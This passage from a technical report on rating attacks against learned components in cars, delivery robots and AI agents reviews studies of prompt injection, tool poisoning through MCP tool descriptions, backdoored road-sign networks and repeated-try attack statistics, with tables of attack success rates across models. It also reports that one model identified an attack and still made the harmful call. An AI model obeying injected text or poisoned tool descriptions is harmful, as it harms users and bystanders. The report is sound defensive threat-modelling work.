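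The delivery entry should state whether the content is true text or a false signal, and which part of the prompt it enters. In the kitchen simulation, this affected which robots acted on a notice and how long a sequence they could carry out. The analyst should also note whether the system stores the content, because a poisoned memory can affect tasks long after the attacker has lost access.

Whether an attack requires the user to do something needs a more detailed answer than yes or no. Requiring the user to ask for the week's meetings offers little protection because people do that anyway, whereas typing a six-digit pairing code is unusual. An attack on a robot whose camera is always on may require no user action.

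Multiplying the three answers into one number, as the CVSS formula does, can hide who is able to carry out an attack. An email that works only when the user asks for a summary has a weight of 0.85 for its network vector and 0.62 for the user's action. A sign classed as adjacent has a weight of 0.62 for its vector and 0.85 because it needs no user action. If complexity and privileges are the same, both attacks score 2.84, although people all over the world can send the email and only people on one street can put up the sign.

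Keeping the answers separate avoids this, but leaves some routes with no fixed order. An analyst can safely rank one route above another if it is at least as open on every question and more open on at least one. The street sign ranks above lidar spoofing, since more people can attempt it and neither needs the user. The analyst can't rank the sign and the email this way, because far more people can send the email but the sign doesn't depend on the user. Their order depends on the deployment, for instance on how busy the street is and how often the user asks for summaries.

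A designer cannot always limit who can supply a learned component's input. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication presumes a closed set of trusted people, such as the members of a household. A robot on a public street has no such set, and it may have to obey a sign held up by a road worker it has never encountered.

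## How can the complexity of a learned component's input be measured?

If a robot has to accept words from strangers, its security depends on what those words can do to the component that reads them. Valasek and Miller, and later Salfer and Eckert, judged car components partly by the amount of code that handles the input, but this measure doesn't work for a learned component. Possible replacements range from counting the component's inputs to attacking it and recording how often the attack succeeds.

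### Why counting code fails for a neural network

For ordinary software, code size is a reasonable guide to the complexity of the input. A program that reads a phone's contact list has to find where each name ends, reserve memory for it and handle unexpected characters. Programmers write instructions for each of these jobs and can make a mistake in any of them, such as reserving 64 bytes for a name without checking its length. More kinds of data require more instructions, which create more opportunities for mistakes. Each mistake is in a specific part of the code, so once someone finds it, the manufacturer can add the missing check and stop that attack.

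A neural network processes its input with very little code. At each layer, the program multiplies the layer's input by a long list of numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. These steps are the same for every input. The weights, which come from training, determine how different pictures or sentences affect the output.

*RMF* (Schröder and Breier, 2024), which presents a framework for measuring attacks on machine-learning models in automated driving, uses a small network that recognises German road signs. A programmer can define the network's nine layers in about nine lines of code, but the layer sizes imply about 1.4 million weights. The researchers planted a backdoor by tampering with half of the training images, and accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.06, apparently on images containing the trigger. The code that reads a sign did not change, so a metric based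 on lines of code would score both versions the same.

Line counts remain useful for the ordinary software around a model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws in 11 agent frameworks. Engineers can locate and patch such flaws.

A weakness in the weights is harder to remove. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses in training its models. An early version found a method that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time. After further training, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol is below 10 percent, so the weakness is much smaller but still there. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

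An attack that succeeds once may fail when repeated. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of successful attacks in a public competition and reran a selection of them. The attacks succeeded again at least half the time, but not always, on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken.

### Channels, length and free text

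An analyst can count a model's input channels from a design diagram. The count shows how many channels need monitoring, but it is a poor measure of complexity because an attacker may need only one open channel.

The kind of channel also affects how often attacks succeed, but the ranking of channels differs between models. In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.8 percent of tries when the agent called tools, 3.1 percent when it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, and 2.5 percent when it wrote code. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, succeeded much more often when it used graphical interfaces (16.2 percent) than when it used tools (8.9 percent). According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 without added safeguards resists attacks through a graphical interface better than Claude Sonnet 5 does, but Sonnet 5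 does better in a web browser, where the attack success rate is 0.93 percent for Sonnet 5 and 3.7 percent for Opus 5.

The length of input that a channel accepts is just as easy to determine. A strict limit rules out attacks that depend on a long fake rulebook. But in the Gemini demonstration, instructions that fit in the title of a calendar invitation were enough to raise the shutters, so a limit short enough to be safe would often be too short for the channel's ordinary purpose. An attacker may also be able to spread instructions over several messages. The results of the tests described below are not broken down by length, so they don't help in choosing a limit.

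A more informative measure is whether a channel accepts free text or only choices from a fixed list. With a fixed list, ordinary software can reject any other input, and engineers can test every option. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) describe a free-text case in *MATRA*, a threat-modelling method for agents. An agent answers a small company's support emails, and a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment. Cutting off the agent's command line from the network removes one way to steal data, but the likelihood that the model is manipulated stays high because the agent must still read customers' emails.

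This distinction can't separate two models that read the same text, so any difference in how vulnerable they are has to be measured. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) ran the same automated attack against several models. It succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against Kimi K3 and in 34 against Gemini 4 Argon.

### What the attack tests allowed

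A success rate can be the share of tries that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one try succeeded, and the two are easy to confuse. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser 31 percent of the time, and The Decoder reported 3.7 percent for Opus 5. The test had 129 environments. The first figure matches 40 of them, but the second doesn't match any whole number of environments and is presumably a share of tries, so comparing the two would exaggerate the improvement.

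The tests also give attackers very different advantages. Dziemian and colleagues worked with model developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Their 464 participants could read the conversation their text would enter, knew the exact action they had to cause, and could try again after seeing the agent's response. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts.

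For its Claude Opus 5 system card (2026), Anthropic replayed 1,130 attacks that people had developed against other models in a later set of scenarios. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an adaptive attacker, says that Google also replays a fixed set of competition attacks in its reports. Replayed attacks can't adjust to the new model. For other tests, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade had practised on the coding scenarios against earlier models and trained directly on the graphical-interface scenarios.

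Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model. The table shows results for models without added safeguards, except that the GPT-5.6 Sol test used the model's public service, which may include safeguards.

| Test | What the attacker had | Model | Tries that succeeded | Scenarios broken |
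|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Full view of the conversation, repeated tries | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 13 of 37 |
| Public competition | The same | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 37 of 37 |
| Replay | Fixed attacks, up to 15 tries | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Replay | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Shade, coding | Practice on earlier models, 200 tries per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
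| Shade, graphical interface | Practice on the test scenarios, 200 tries per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Agent swarm | Shared notes, 320 tries per scenario | Gemini 4 Argon | Not reported | 34 of 100 |

(For the replay, the last column is the probability of a success within 15 tries. The Shade results are for Opus 5 with extended reasoning turned on.)

The measured attack rate also depends on what counts as success. Most attacks in the competition counted only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of tries, nearly twice its official rate, because its reply failed the other criteria in almost half of those cases. For a delivery robot, the 16 percent figure would be more relevant, because a collision causes damage whether or not the robot reports it.

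In the swarm test, the attacker's goal was a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health reading when the user had asked to book a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals because a model may refuse an obviously harmful action even after accepting the attacker's instruction. Such a goal seems closer to the robot's situation, where "drive to this position" looks harmless to a model that has no information about what is there.

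A single model's failure rate can vary greatly with the type of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, a kind of attack that OpenAI had used in its training, but on 3.1 percent of single tries in the replay of indirect injections. The ranking of models can change too. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that in a study of chat models by the security vendor Cisco, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest rate, about 8 percent, when attackers could continue the conversation. These results concern chat rather than agents, but they suggest that one type of test is not enough to rank models.

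### Why a hundred tries are not a hundred independent chances

Suppose an attack has a 1 percent chance of success per try and the tries are independent. The chance of failing 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has a 63 percent chance of at least one success. For a chance p per try and k tries, the formula is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This formula has the same form as Salfer and Eckert's formula for flaws in code, but uses the number of tries instead of the number of lines. The next table compares it with measured results, including an older Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

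| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replay | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

All the measured values are lower, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the graphical-interface test, 0.54 percent of 2,800 tries succeeded, which is about 15, all in one scenario. The success rate was about 7.5 percent in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average does not represent either group.

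If one scenario in ten has a 10 percent chance of being broken on each try and the rest have none, the average chance is 1 percent. After 100 tries, the attacker will almost certainly have broken only the weak scenarios, which are 10 percent of the total. If every scenario had a 1 percent chance per try, the attacker would be expected to break about 63 percent of them.

Attack attempts can also resemble each other. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, built on one template, across 21 of the 41 scenarios. Zorz likewise warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times. If an idea doesn't work on a model, trying a hundred rewordings of it is less useful than trying a hundred different ideas.

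An attacker who learns can do better than the formula predicts. The swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. At a constant rate, it would have broken 26 within 320 tries, but it broke 34. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the strongest attacking agents consulted the shared ranking more often after they ran out of prepared strategies. This may explain why the success rate increased.

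Learning also carried over from one scenario to the next. In a test against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the swarm started without stored strategies and did not succeed within 150 tries in 35 percent of scenarios. When it could save successful methods for later scenarios, it failed in only 5 percent.

The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound, and an analyst should use a measured curve where one exists. They also have to estimate how many tries a real attacker would get. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and that repeated tries make detection more likely. But one malicious web page can attack every agent that reads it. An attacker who puts a sign on a lamp post gets a new try with each passing robot, though robots that run the same model and see the same words will tend to fail or resist together.

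### Measuring damage and effort separately

A success rate doesn't include what the attack cost. Schröder and Breier measured cost and damage separately, following ISO/IEC 27004, a standard for measuring information security. Their backdoor attack on the road-sign network produced four results:

- Damage of 4.62, which is supposed to be the sum of the shortfalls from a perfect score on accuracy and three related measures.
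- 21 attack steps, made up of 10 for what the attacker needs to know, 6 for reaching the goal and 5 for targeting a particular label.
- 1,037 seconds of attack time, including training the network.
- 9 percent of a desktop computer's processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory.

The damage figure is wrong. Each shortfall can be at most 1, so the total can't exceed 4, and the values in the paper add up to 3.89. The mistake doesn't affect the main conclusion, which is that no single value can express the attacker's effort because seconds, steps and computer memory have no common unit.

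That conclusion is perhaps too strong, since the car standard's points and Salfer and Eckert's sums of money both reduce effort to a single value by convention. The convention strongly affects the result, as when one published exploit moved the Bluetooth example from very low to high feasibility. Schröder and Breier avoid this problem, but they called the risk critical even though they had too little data to say whether 21 steps is a lot.

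None of the effort figures reflects the hardest requirement, which is that the attacker must alter half of the training images. That might be easy with a public dataset but almost impossible with a manufacturer's own. The network also had no defences, and the reported results cover only one attack, so the case study is more useful as a way of organising measurements than as evidence about real vehicles.

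The same separation works for prompt injection, where the attacker's main requirements are the number of tries, a model to attack with and advance knowledge of the target. The attacker's model can determine the result. In the main comparison by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon withstood three weaker Gemini attackers in every scenario for 150 tries, but Argon as the attacker broke it in 13 percent of scenarios. A rating that gave only "0 percent" or "13 percent" would omit the attacker's model, which explains the difference.

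### How quickly a success rate goes out of date

Measured rates become obsolete when a developer updates the model or someone finds a better attack, which is a serious objection to using them. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03 percent for Opus 4.8 to 0.56 percent for Opus 5. A better attack raises the rate. Kurakin and colleagues note that replayed competition attacks succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models, but their new attacker broke the strongest of those models in a third of scenarios.

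Structural measures of input complexity stay valid longer than tests of a particular model, because a channel that accepts free text from strangers will still accept it after the model is updated. However, structural measures can't show whether the update helped. Test results go out of date, but so do ordinary feasibility ratings, which is why Breier and Hou rate hardware attacks for someone repeating an attack that others have developed.

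A high attack success rate shows that a particular version of a model is vulnerable, but a low rate shows only that a particular attacker failed, and a stronger one may succeed. It therefore makes sense to give any channel that accepts free text from strangers the highest rating for input complexity, and to use measured rates only to choose between models that will read it. A low rate would not justify lowering the channel's rating.

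Van hamme and colleagues still rely on expert judgement to estimate likelihood and suggest that attack tests could improve the calibration of these estimates. For this purpose, test reports must give separate results for each scenario and state the model version, the date, the active safeguards, the attacker's abilities and the number of tries. The delivery robot's operator would have to repeat the test whenever the cloud provider replaced the model, even if nothing on the robot had changed.

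## What does a message format leave unsaid about a learned interface?

Ordinary software can check the format of data passing through an agent's interfaces, but an image, a tool call or a motor command can pass every such check and still lead to the wrong action. Most messages inside a car give an attacker few options, because each has a fixed layout and engineers decide in advance what every bit means.

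### Decoding a message on the CAN bus

A classic CAN message, or frame, has an identifier, a length code and up to eight bytes of data, as illustrated by a recorded example from Kvaser, a maker of CAN equipment. The data contains no labels or units, so engineers keep the rules for interpreting it in a signal database, often a DBC file. In an example from lenord.me's *Defining CANBus messages with a DBC file*, a message's entry lists its identifier, name, length and sending unit. Each signal in the message, such as a temperature, has its own entry. According to CSS Electronics' *CAN DBC File Explained*, this entry gives the signal's first bit, length, byte order, scale and offset, and can include a minimum and maximum.

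Message 985 in Automotive Grade Linux's *The CAN signal specification for the AGL virtual car* is eight bytes long and includes the engine speed, which takes up the third and fourth bytes. Suppose those bytes contain 31 and 64. The receiving software combines them into one raw number, 31 × 256 + 64 = 8,000, and converts it with this formula:

physical value = raw value × scale + offset

The scale is 0.25 and the offset is 0, so the engine is turning at 2,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). Other signals need a nonzero offset. In another example from Kvaser, a raw coolant temperature of 10,716 with a scale of 0.03125 and an offset of −273 gives 61.875 °C.

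The database lets software check a message in several ways. The rate check also requires a record of normal traffic.

| Check | Example from message 985 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight bytes | Any eight bytes pass |
| Range | Engine speed from 0 to 16,383.75 rpm | 16 bits at this scale cannot express a value outside the range |
| Permitted states | Low-fuel flag is 0 or 1 | A one-bit flag has no other values |
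| Sender | The unit listed in the database | The message contains no proof of who sent it |
| Rate | The usual number of messages per second | An attacker may be able to keep to the usual rate |

The range check can reject a message only if an engineer sets a tighter limit, such as the highest speed the engine can reach. The database can also contain mistakes. Automotive Grade Linux's written formula for the fuel level inverts the fraction, which would make a full tank 650 percent.

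### Detecting injected messages by their rate

The rate check is useful against an attacker who is already on the bus. Valasek and Miller observed that car networks are highly regular because only computers use them. All the injection attacks they knew of used either diagnostic messages or ordinary messages sent at a much higher rate than normal.

The rate rises because the genuine unit keeps sending. If it sends a message 10 times a second and an attacker matches that rate, the target unit receives 20 messages a second, half with true values and half with false ones. Attackers therefore send faster to make the target act on the false values. Valasek and Miller found rates 20 to 100 times higher than normal, which would be 200 to 1,000 messages a second in this example.

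They built a small device that plugs into a car's diagnostic port and learns the normal traffic on the bus. When it detects an anomaly, it short-circuits the bus, which stops all messages. They wrote that attack detection worked "quite well" in early tests but gave no detection or false-alarm rates. False alarms would matter because the device blocks genuine messages too.

Valasek and Miller acknowledged an exception to this method. An attacker who controls the unit that normally sends a message can change the message's contents without sending extra messages. Cryptographic signatures would not help, because the attacker could sign with that unit's keys. Giving a sensor false input has the same effect, because the genuine unit reports the false value at the normal rate.

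Most attacks on agents resemble this exception. A model that follows an injected instruction is still the system's legitimate source of tool calls, so checking the sender does not reveal the attack. An agent's calls also vary with its tasks, which makes an unusual rate harder to define. An attacker needs only one unwanted request to open a lock, and that request does not have to compete with a stream of genuine ones.

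### Valid files and valid tool calls

Software can confirm that an image file has the right structure or that a calendar title is short enough. These checks don't cover what the image or title means, so a valid file can still contain an instruction.

Some formats separate numbers from text, which solves part of this problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A program called a server offers the tools, and the application that runs the model requests a list of them and adds it to the model's prompt. Each tool has a name, a prose description and an input schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts in machine-readable form. It can also have an output schema for its replies.

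*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, includes a weather tool whose reply must give temperature and humidity as numbers and conditions as text. The application can reject a reply that has a word in place of the temperature. But if the conditions are "partly cloudy" followed by an order to unlock the door, the reply still fits the schema.

A tool call can also fit its schema and still be the wrong action. When an injected instruction made Google's assistant open a window, the assistant used a real tool for its intended purpose. A schema could require a known window and a position between 0 and 100 percent, but it could not exclude this call, because the same call would be correct if the resident had asked for it.

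The harm can lie in a single argument. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested attacks in which a user asks an agent to send an email and hidden text tells the model to change the recipient to the attacker's address. The new address is as valid as the old one. Such changes to arguments made up about half of the study's test cases. (The paper gives 1,348 cases in total, but its counts for the three types of attack add up to 1,497.)

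Some schemas check very little. For example, the MCP specification includes a database tool that accepts any command as text, so its schema doesn't distinguish reading a record from deleting it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an untrusted code generator and validating everything it produces before other software runs it. Validation stops malformed calls, but MCP servers normally return an error message that helps the model correct the call and try again, even when the call came from an attacker's instruction.

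### Poisoned tool descriptions

In a car, engineers write the signal database before production, and a control unit doesn't take new definitions from the bus. An MCP server supplies its own tool descriptions while the system is running, and the model reads them as part of its prompt. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts an instruction in a description. For example, the description of a supposed clock tool might include an instruction to read a private key first.

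Wang and colleagues added poisoned tools to the tool lists of 45 real servers, which had 353 genuine tools in total, and tested 20 model configurations. An attack counted as successful if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the attacker's instruction. The poisoned tool's description alone could cause this, so the agent never had to run the poisoned tool. The average success rate was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini. No model explicitly refused in more than 3 percent of cases.

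The effective descriptions stated when to act, what to do and why it was necessary, for instance as a security check before any file operation. Attack texts from earlier benchmarks contained only the action, and almost none worked when moved into a description. A description isn't tied to a particular moment, so the model probably needs a stated condition for when to follow the instruction.

These tests recorded which calls the models requested but did not carry them out. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) also ran the tools. They tested combinations of 18 models and 45 attack scenarios in 11 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. The agents had access to a planted secret, and a test server recorded anything the agents sent to the server.

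Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the combinations that produced a result, with rates from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 failed only 10 times, but in four of those cases it identified the text as an attack and still made the harmful call, so a warning in a model's written output is not a reliable safeguard.

The test server received the secret in 12 percent of the successful attacks. The figure is low partly because of the test's design: about half of the successes were calls to the attacker's own tools, which recorded the request but sent nothing to the server. The overall attack success rate is therefore better evidence that models obey descriptions than of how often data would leak.

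The results also depend on the attack text and the setup. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more than 60 percent of the time in the test by Wang and colleagues but only 3.6 percent of the time in the newer one. The two studies used different attacks and counted success differently, so the gap is weak evidence of whether the model became safer.

None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for instructions or compared a tool's new description with its old one, although a server can change its tools after the user has approved them. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four vendors five reports about these weaknesses, and the vendors rejected all five.

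Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a July revision under which a server's tool list may no longer differ between connections. This makes it harder for a server to show a harmless list to a reviewer and a poisoned one to a victim, but not impossible, because the list can still change over time or depend on the caller's permissions.

### Motor commands within the permitted range

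Suppose the delivery robot's controller accepts speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second. A command to drive at 1.5 metres per second is within range whether the pavement is empty or a child is standing in front of the robot. A speed limit can reduce the damage, but a format can't determine which permitted speed suits the scene.

Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who forges an object's position or the robot's record of its surroundings can make a planner choose the wrong action while it follows the user's original request. The system then contains no malicious text, and every command can have the correct format.

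Small errors can also add up. Liu and colleagues describe backdoor research shifting from obviously unsafe outputs towards subtle drift in a robot's movements. An uncorrected heading error of one degree puts a robot about 35 centimetres off course after 20 metres. That could take it off a narrow pavement, although each steering command would look normal on its own.

### How much a narrow format helps

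Formats still limit what an attacker can send. The number of bits a field can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values it allows, so a choice among eight values carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A free field of 200 characters, each chosen from 95 printable characters, carries 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,300 bits, which is roughly the data in 20 full CAN messages.

Most combinations of 200 characters are gibberish, so readable text of that length carries much less than 1,300 bits. It can still hold an instruction to wait until the user says "thanks" and then open the window, whereas a field with eight values is too small to hold one. Some designs rely on this difference by passing only structured values to the model that acts.

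Shaikh and Montaruli's results give some evidence that formats help even when nobody designed them to. In one scenario, the attacker hid text in a tool's name, and in seven frameworks the model-hosting service rejected the name because it contained forbidden characters. One of those seven, Pydantic AI, also rejects duplicate tool names, which blocked many of the scenarios in which the malicious tool copied a genuine tool's name. Pydantic AI's overall attack success rate was 16.6 percent, compared with 23.4 to 26.1 percent for nine of the other setups.

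A rule that limits which characters are allowed may still leave room for a lot of information. The MCP specification recommends tool names of up to 128 characters, drawn from 65 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Such a name can hold about 770 bits, enough for a sentence with underscores in place of spaces. For a tool that needs no arguments, the specification recommends a tighter format, a schema that accepts only an empty set of arguments, so the model can decide only whether to call the tool.

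A narrow field can still be dangerous, because the number of bits measures how much an attacker can express, but not the harm that a particular message can do. If one of eight values unlocks a door, an attacker needs only that value. Small fields can also leak data through repeated use. At 3 bits per call, an agent could send out a 128-bit secret key in 43 calls.

### Why natural language has no recogniser

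Language-theoretic security is an approach to software design that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, a set of strings defined by exact rules. A recogniser, software that applies those rules, should accept or reject the whole input before any other code acts on it. Without one, a program may check and use part of the input before discovering that the rest is invalid, and an attacker can exploit the steps the program has already taken.

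The approach also favours formats simple enough for a recogniser to decide correctly whether any given input is valid. If the rules are complex enough, no program can do this for every possible input.

A recogniser for message 985 is easy to write, and a schema validator can check the form of a tool call in the same way. But a language model will process any string of text, including misspelt words, mixed languages and broken grammar. A developer could restrict the text to a small set of fixed commands, but would lose most of the reason for using a language model.

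Even a complete grammar of English would not be enough to tell legitimate requests from attacks. "Open the window" is a legitimate request when the resident types it and an attack when it arrives in a stranger's invitation. A recogniser that examines only the words must accept both or reject both. The recogniser would also need to predict how the model will respond, and the response to the same words can vary with the context or from one try to the next.

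Filters can approximate a recogniser, but they miss some attacks and flag some harmless inputs. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that searched tool descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 percent). A filter based on a trained model may catch more, but it is also a learned component that attackers can try to fool, as the attack on Google's assistant through phone notifications showed.

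### What a fuller interface description would add

Liu and colleagues use the term "semantic authority" for what a piece of content is allowed to do, such as change a goal, invoke a skill or alter a safety rule. An interface description could record this authority along with the format. The table compares what existing descriptions contain with an illustrative entry for the tool that opens the delivery robot's compartments.

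| Item | CAN signal database | MCP tool definition | Fuller entry for the lock tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Length, position, scale, range | Names and types of arguments | A compartment number from 1 to 6 |
| Source | Sending unit | No standard field | Only the order system may choose the compartment |
| Permitted effect | Not included | Prose and optional hints | Releases one lock and changes nothing else |
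| Context | Not included | No standard field | The robot is stationary at the delivery address and the customer has confirmed |

Ordinary software outside the model would have to enforce the entry, for example by comparing the requested compartment with the order and refusing the call if they differed. This check works only if the data it relies on is correct, because a forged position could make the robot appear to be at the right address.

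MCP already has a limited version of this idea. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside sources. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that the defaults are cautious, so an application should assume that a tool without hints can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. Many servers provide no hints, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

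A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. The specification therefore requires applications to distrust such hints unless they come from a trusted server. The blog post distinguishes hints from contracts, which the system enforces. If safety depends on a statement being true, it recommends enforcing that statement through permissions, network controls or isolation of the running program.

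The post lists five proposals for new labels or related features. One, by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would label data by its trustworthiness and sensitivity. Another would flag tools with unsafe output. In spring 2026, Model Context Protocol still listed the trust and sensitivity proposal as a draft, along with one for checks before a tool runs. The group working on the proposals had not decided whether to let labels change from one call to the next. A fixed label can't express a condition such as "only while the robot is stationary".

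Labels can also help prevent dangerous combinations of tools. Willison (2025) describes a proposal by Tim Kellogg to colour a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. The agent would avoid using both kinds in the same session. In a home assistant, reading email would be red and opening a window would be blue, so the assistant could not do both in one session without a further safeguard.

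The rule is simple because nobody has to determine which words influenced the model. Once a model has combined a dispatcher's instruction with the text of a street sign, there is no reliable record of which one caused a tool call, so the safe assumption is that any untrusted text in the prompt could have. A home assistant will sometimes need extra confirmations as a result. The rule affects a delivery robot much more, because its camera is always on, which makes every session red from the start, and nearly all its useful actions are blue.

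## How is the power to cause physical action rated?

A label that marks a tool as able to take critical actions covers both opening a food compartment and driving into a road. To rank the two, an analyst has to judge how much harm each could do and whether anyone could prevent it in time. Car engineers have a method for this, but they developed it for accidental faults, whereas an attacker can wait for the moment when an action would do the most harm.

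### What makes an action dangerous

A moving object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. Suppose the loaded delivery robot weighs 50 kilograms. At 1.5 metres per second it has about 56 joules of energy. At 13 miles per hour, the top speed of Coco's model, it has about 840, or 15 times as much. Bystanders also have less time to react to a faster robot. If a bystander needs 1.5 seconds to notice the robot and step aside, the robot travels about 2.3 metres in that time at the lower speed and 8.7 metres at the higher one.

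The analyst should rate what an action sets in motion, because the actuator's own energy can be misleading. A small motor can open the valve on a steam pipe, and releasing a door lock takes even less energy. The rating should be based on the steam in the first case and on whoever could come through the door in the second.

The same action can also have very different consequences in different physical states, as Ma and colleagues point out. A robot arm that lowers a box onto a table is harmless unless someone's hand is under the box. Reversibility matters too, since an operator can lift the box again but can't undo the injury.

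### Rating a steering fault under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, uses three ratings. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes their scales:

| Rating | Lowest | Highest | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0, no injuries | S3, fatal injuries | How badly the event could hurt people |
| Exposure | E0, almost never | E4, very frequently | How often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous |
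| Controllability | C0, generally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control | Whether an average driver could avoid the harm |

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that engineers can estimate the severity of a collision from the change in speed on impact, which crash statistics link to injuries. Severity does not include damage to property.

If none of the three ratings is zero, engineers add them. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, D. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop the protection against the fault.

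*Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, by Becker, Brewer and colleagues, describes a suitable hazard, in which a car moves sideways further or faster than the driver or another system commanded, or in the opposite direction. One possible cause is a sensor that measures the driver's effort on the steering wheel but reverses its direction. The paper leaves the ratings to a separate report, so the ratings below are illustrative.

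| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp swerve on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Sharp swerve while parking at walking pace | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | None |
| Slight pull on a motorway, attentive driver | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
| Slight pull on a motorway, nobody able to take over | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| Sharp swerve on a narrow bridge the car rarely crosses | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | B |

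The result for the motorway swerve is plausible, because *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some self-steering failures among its examples of level D. For comparison, *Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) rates unintended acceleration as level C.

The two rows for a slight pull differ only in whether someone can correct it. Becker and colleagues distinguish engaged from disengaged drivers in cars that steer and control their speed but still need supervision because, they note, people find it hard to stay engaged when their only task is to monitor. Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general at higher levels of automation, because the person in the car may be unable to drive.

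A delivery robot has no driver, and ISO 26262 doesn't cover pavement robots. The nearest equivalent to controllability is whether a bystander can get out of the way or a remote pilot can stop the robot in time. Most adults can avoid a robot moving at walking pace, but a toddler may not be able to, so it makes sense to rate controllability for the least able person the robot is likely to meet rather than for the standard's "average driver".

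### When the attacker chooses the moment

The standard treats hardware faults as random events and measures them in failures per billion hours of operation. At level D, the target is at most 10. If a million cars each run for 300 hours a year, that allows three dangerous faults a year across the fleet. The same conditions produce the same software error, so software errors are not random in this sense. But a programming mistake, like a hardware fault, is no more likely to take effect on a narrow bridge than elsewhere, so it is reasonable to give less weight to situations that rarely occur.

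An attacker who controls the steering can wait until the vehicle reaches the bridge, so the exposure rating of 2 no longer makes sense. Raising it to 4 moves the hazard from B to D. The attack on Google's assistant was similarly delayed, since nothing happened until the victim said "thanks". Backdoors can also work this way, because the models that Liu and colleagues describe perform normally until the attacker's chosen trigger appears.

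Redundancy also gives less protection against attacks than against random failures. If two independent parts each fail 100 times per billion hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁷ × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻¹⁴. That calculation is of little use if one attacker can reach both parts. An attacker may also make a hazard harder for the driver to control by suppressing the warning light.

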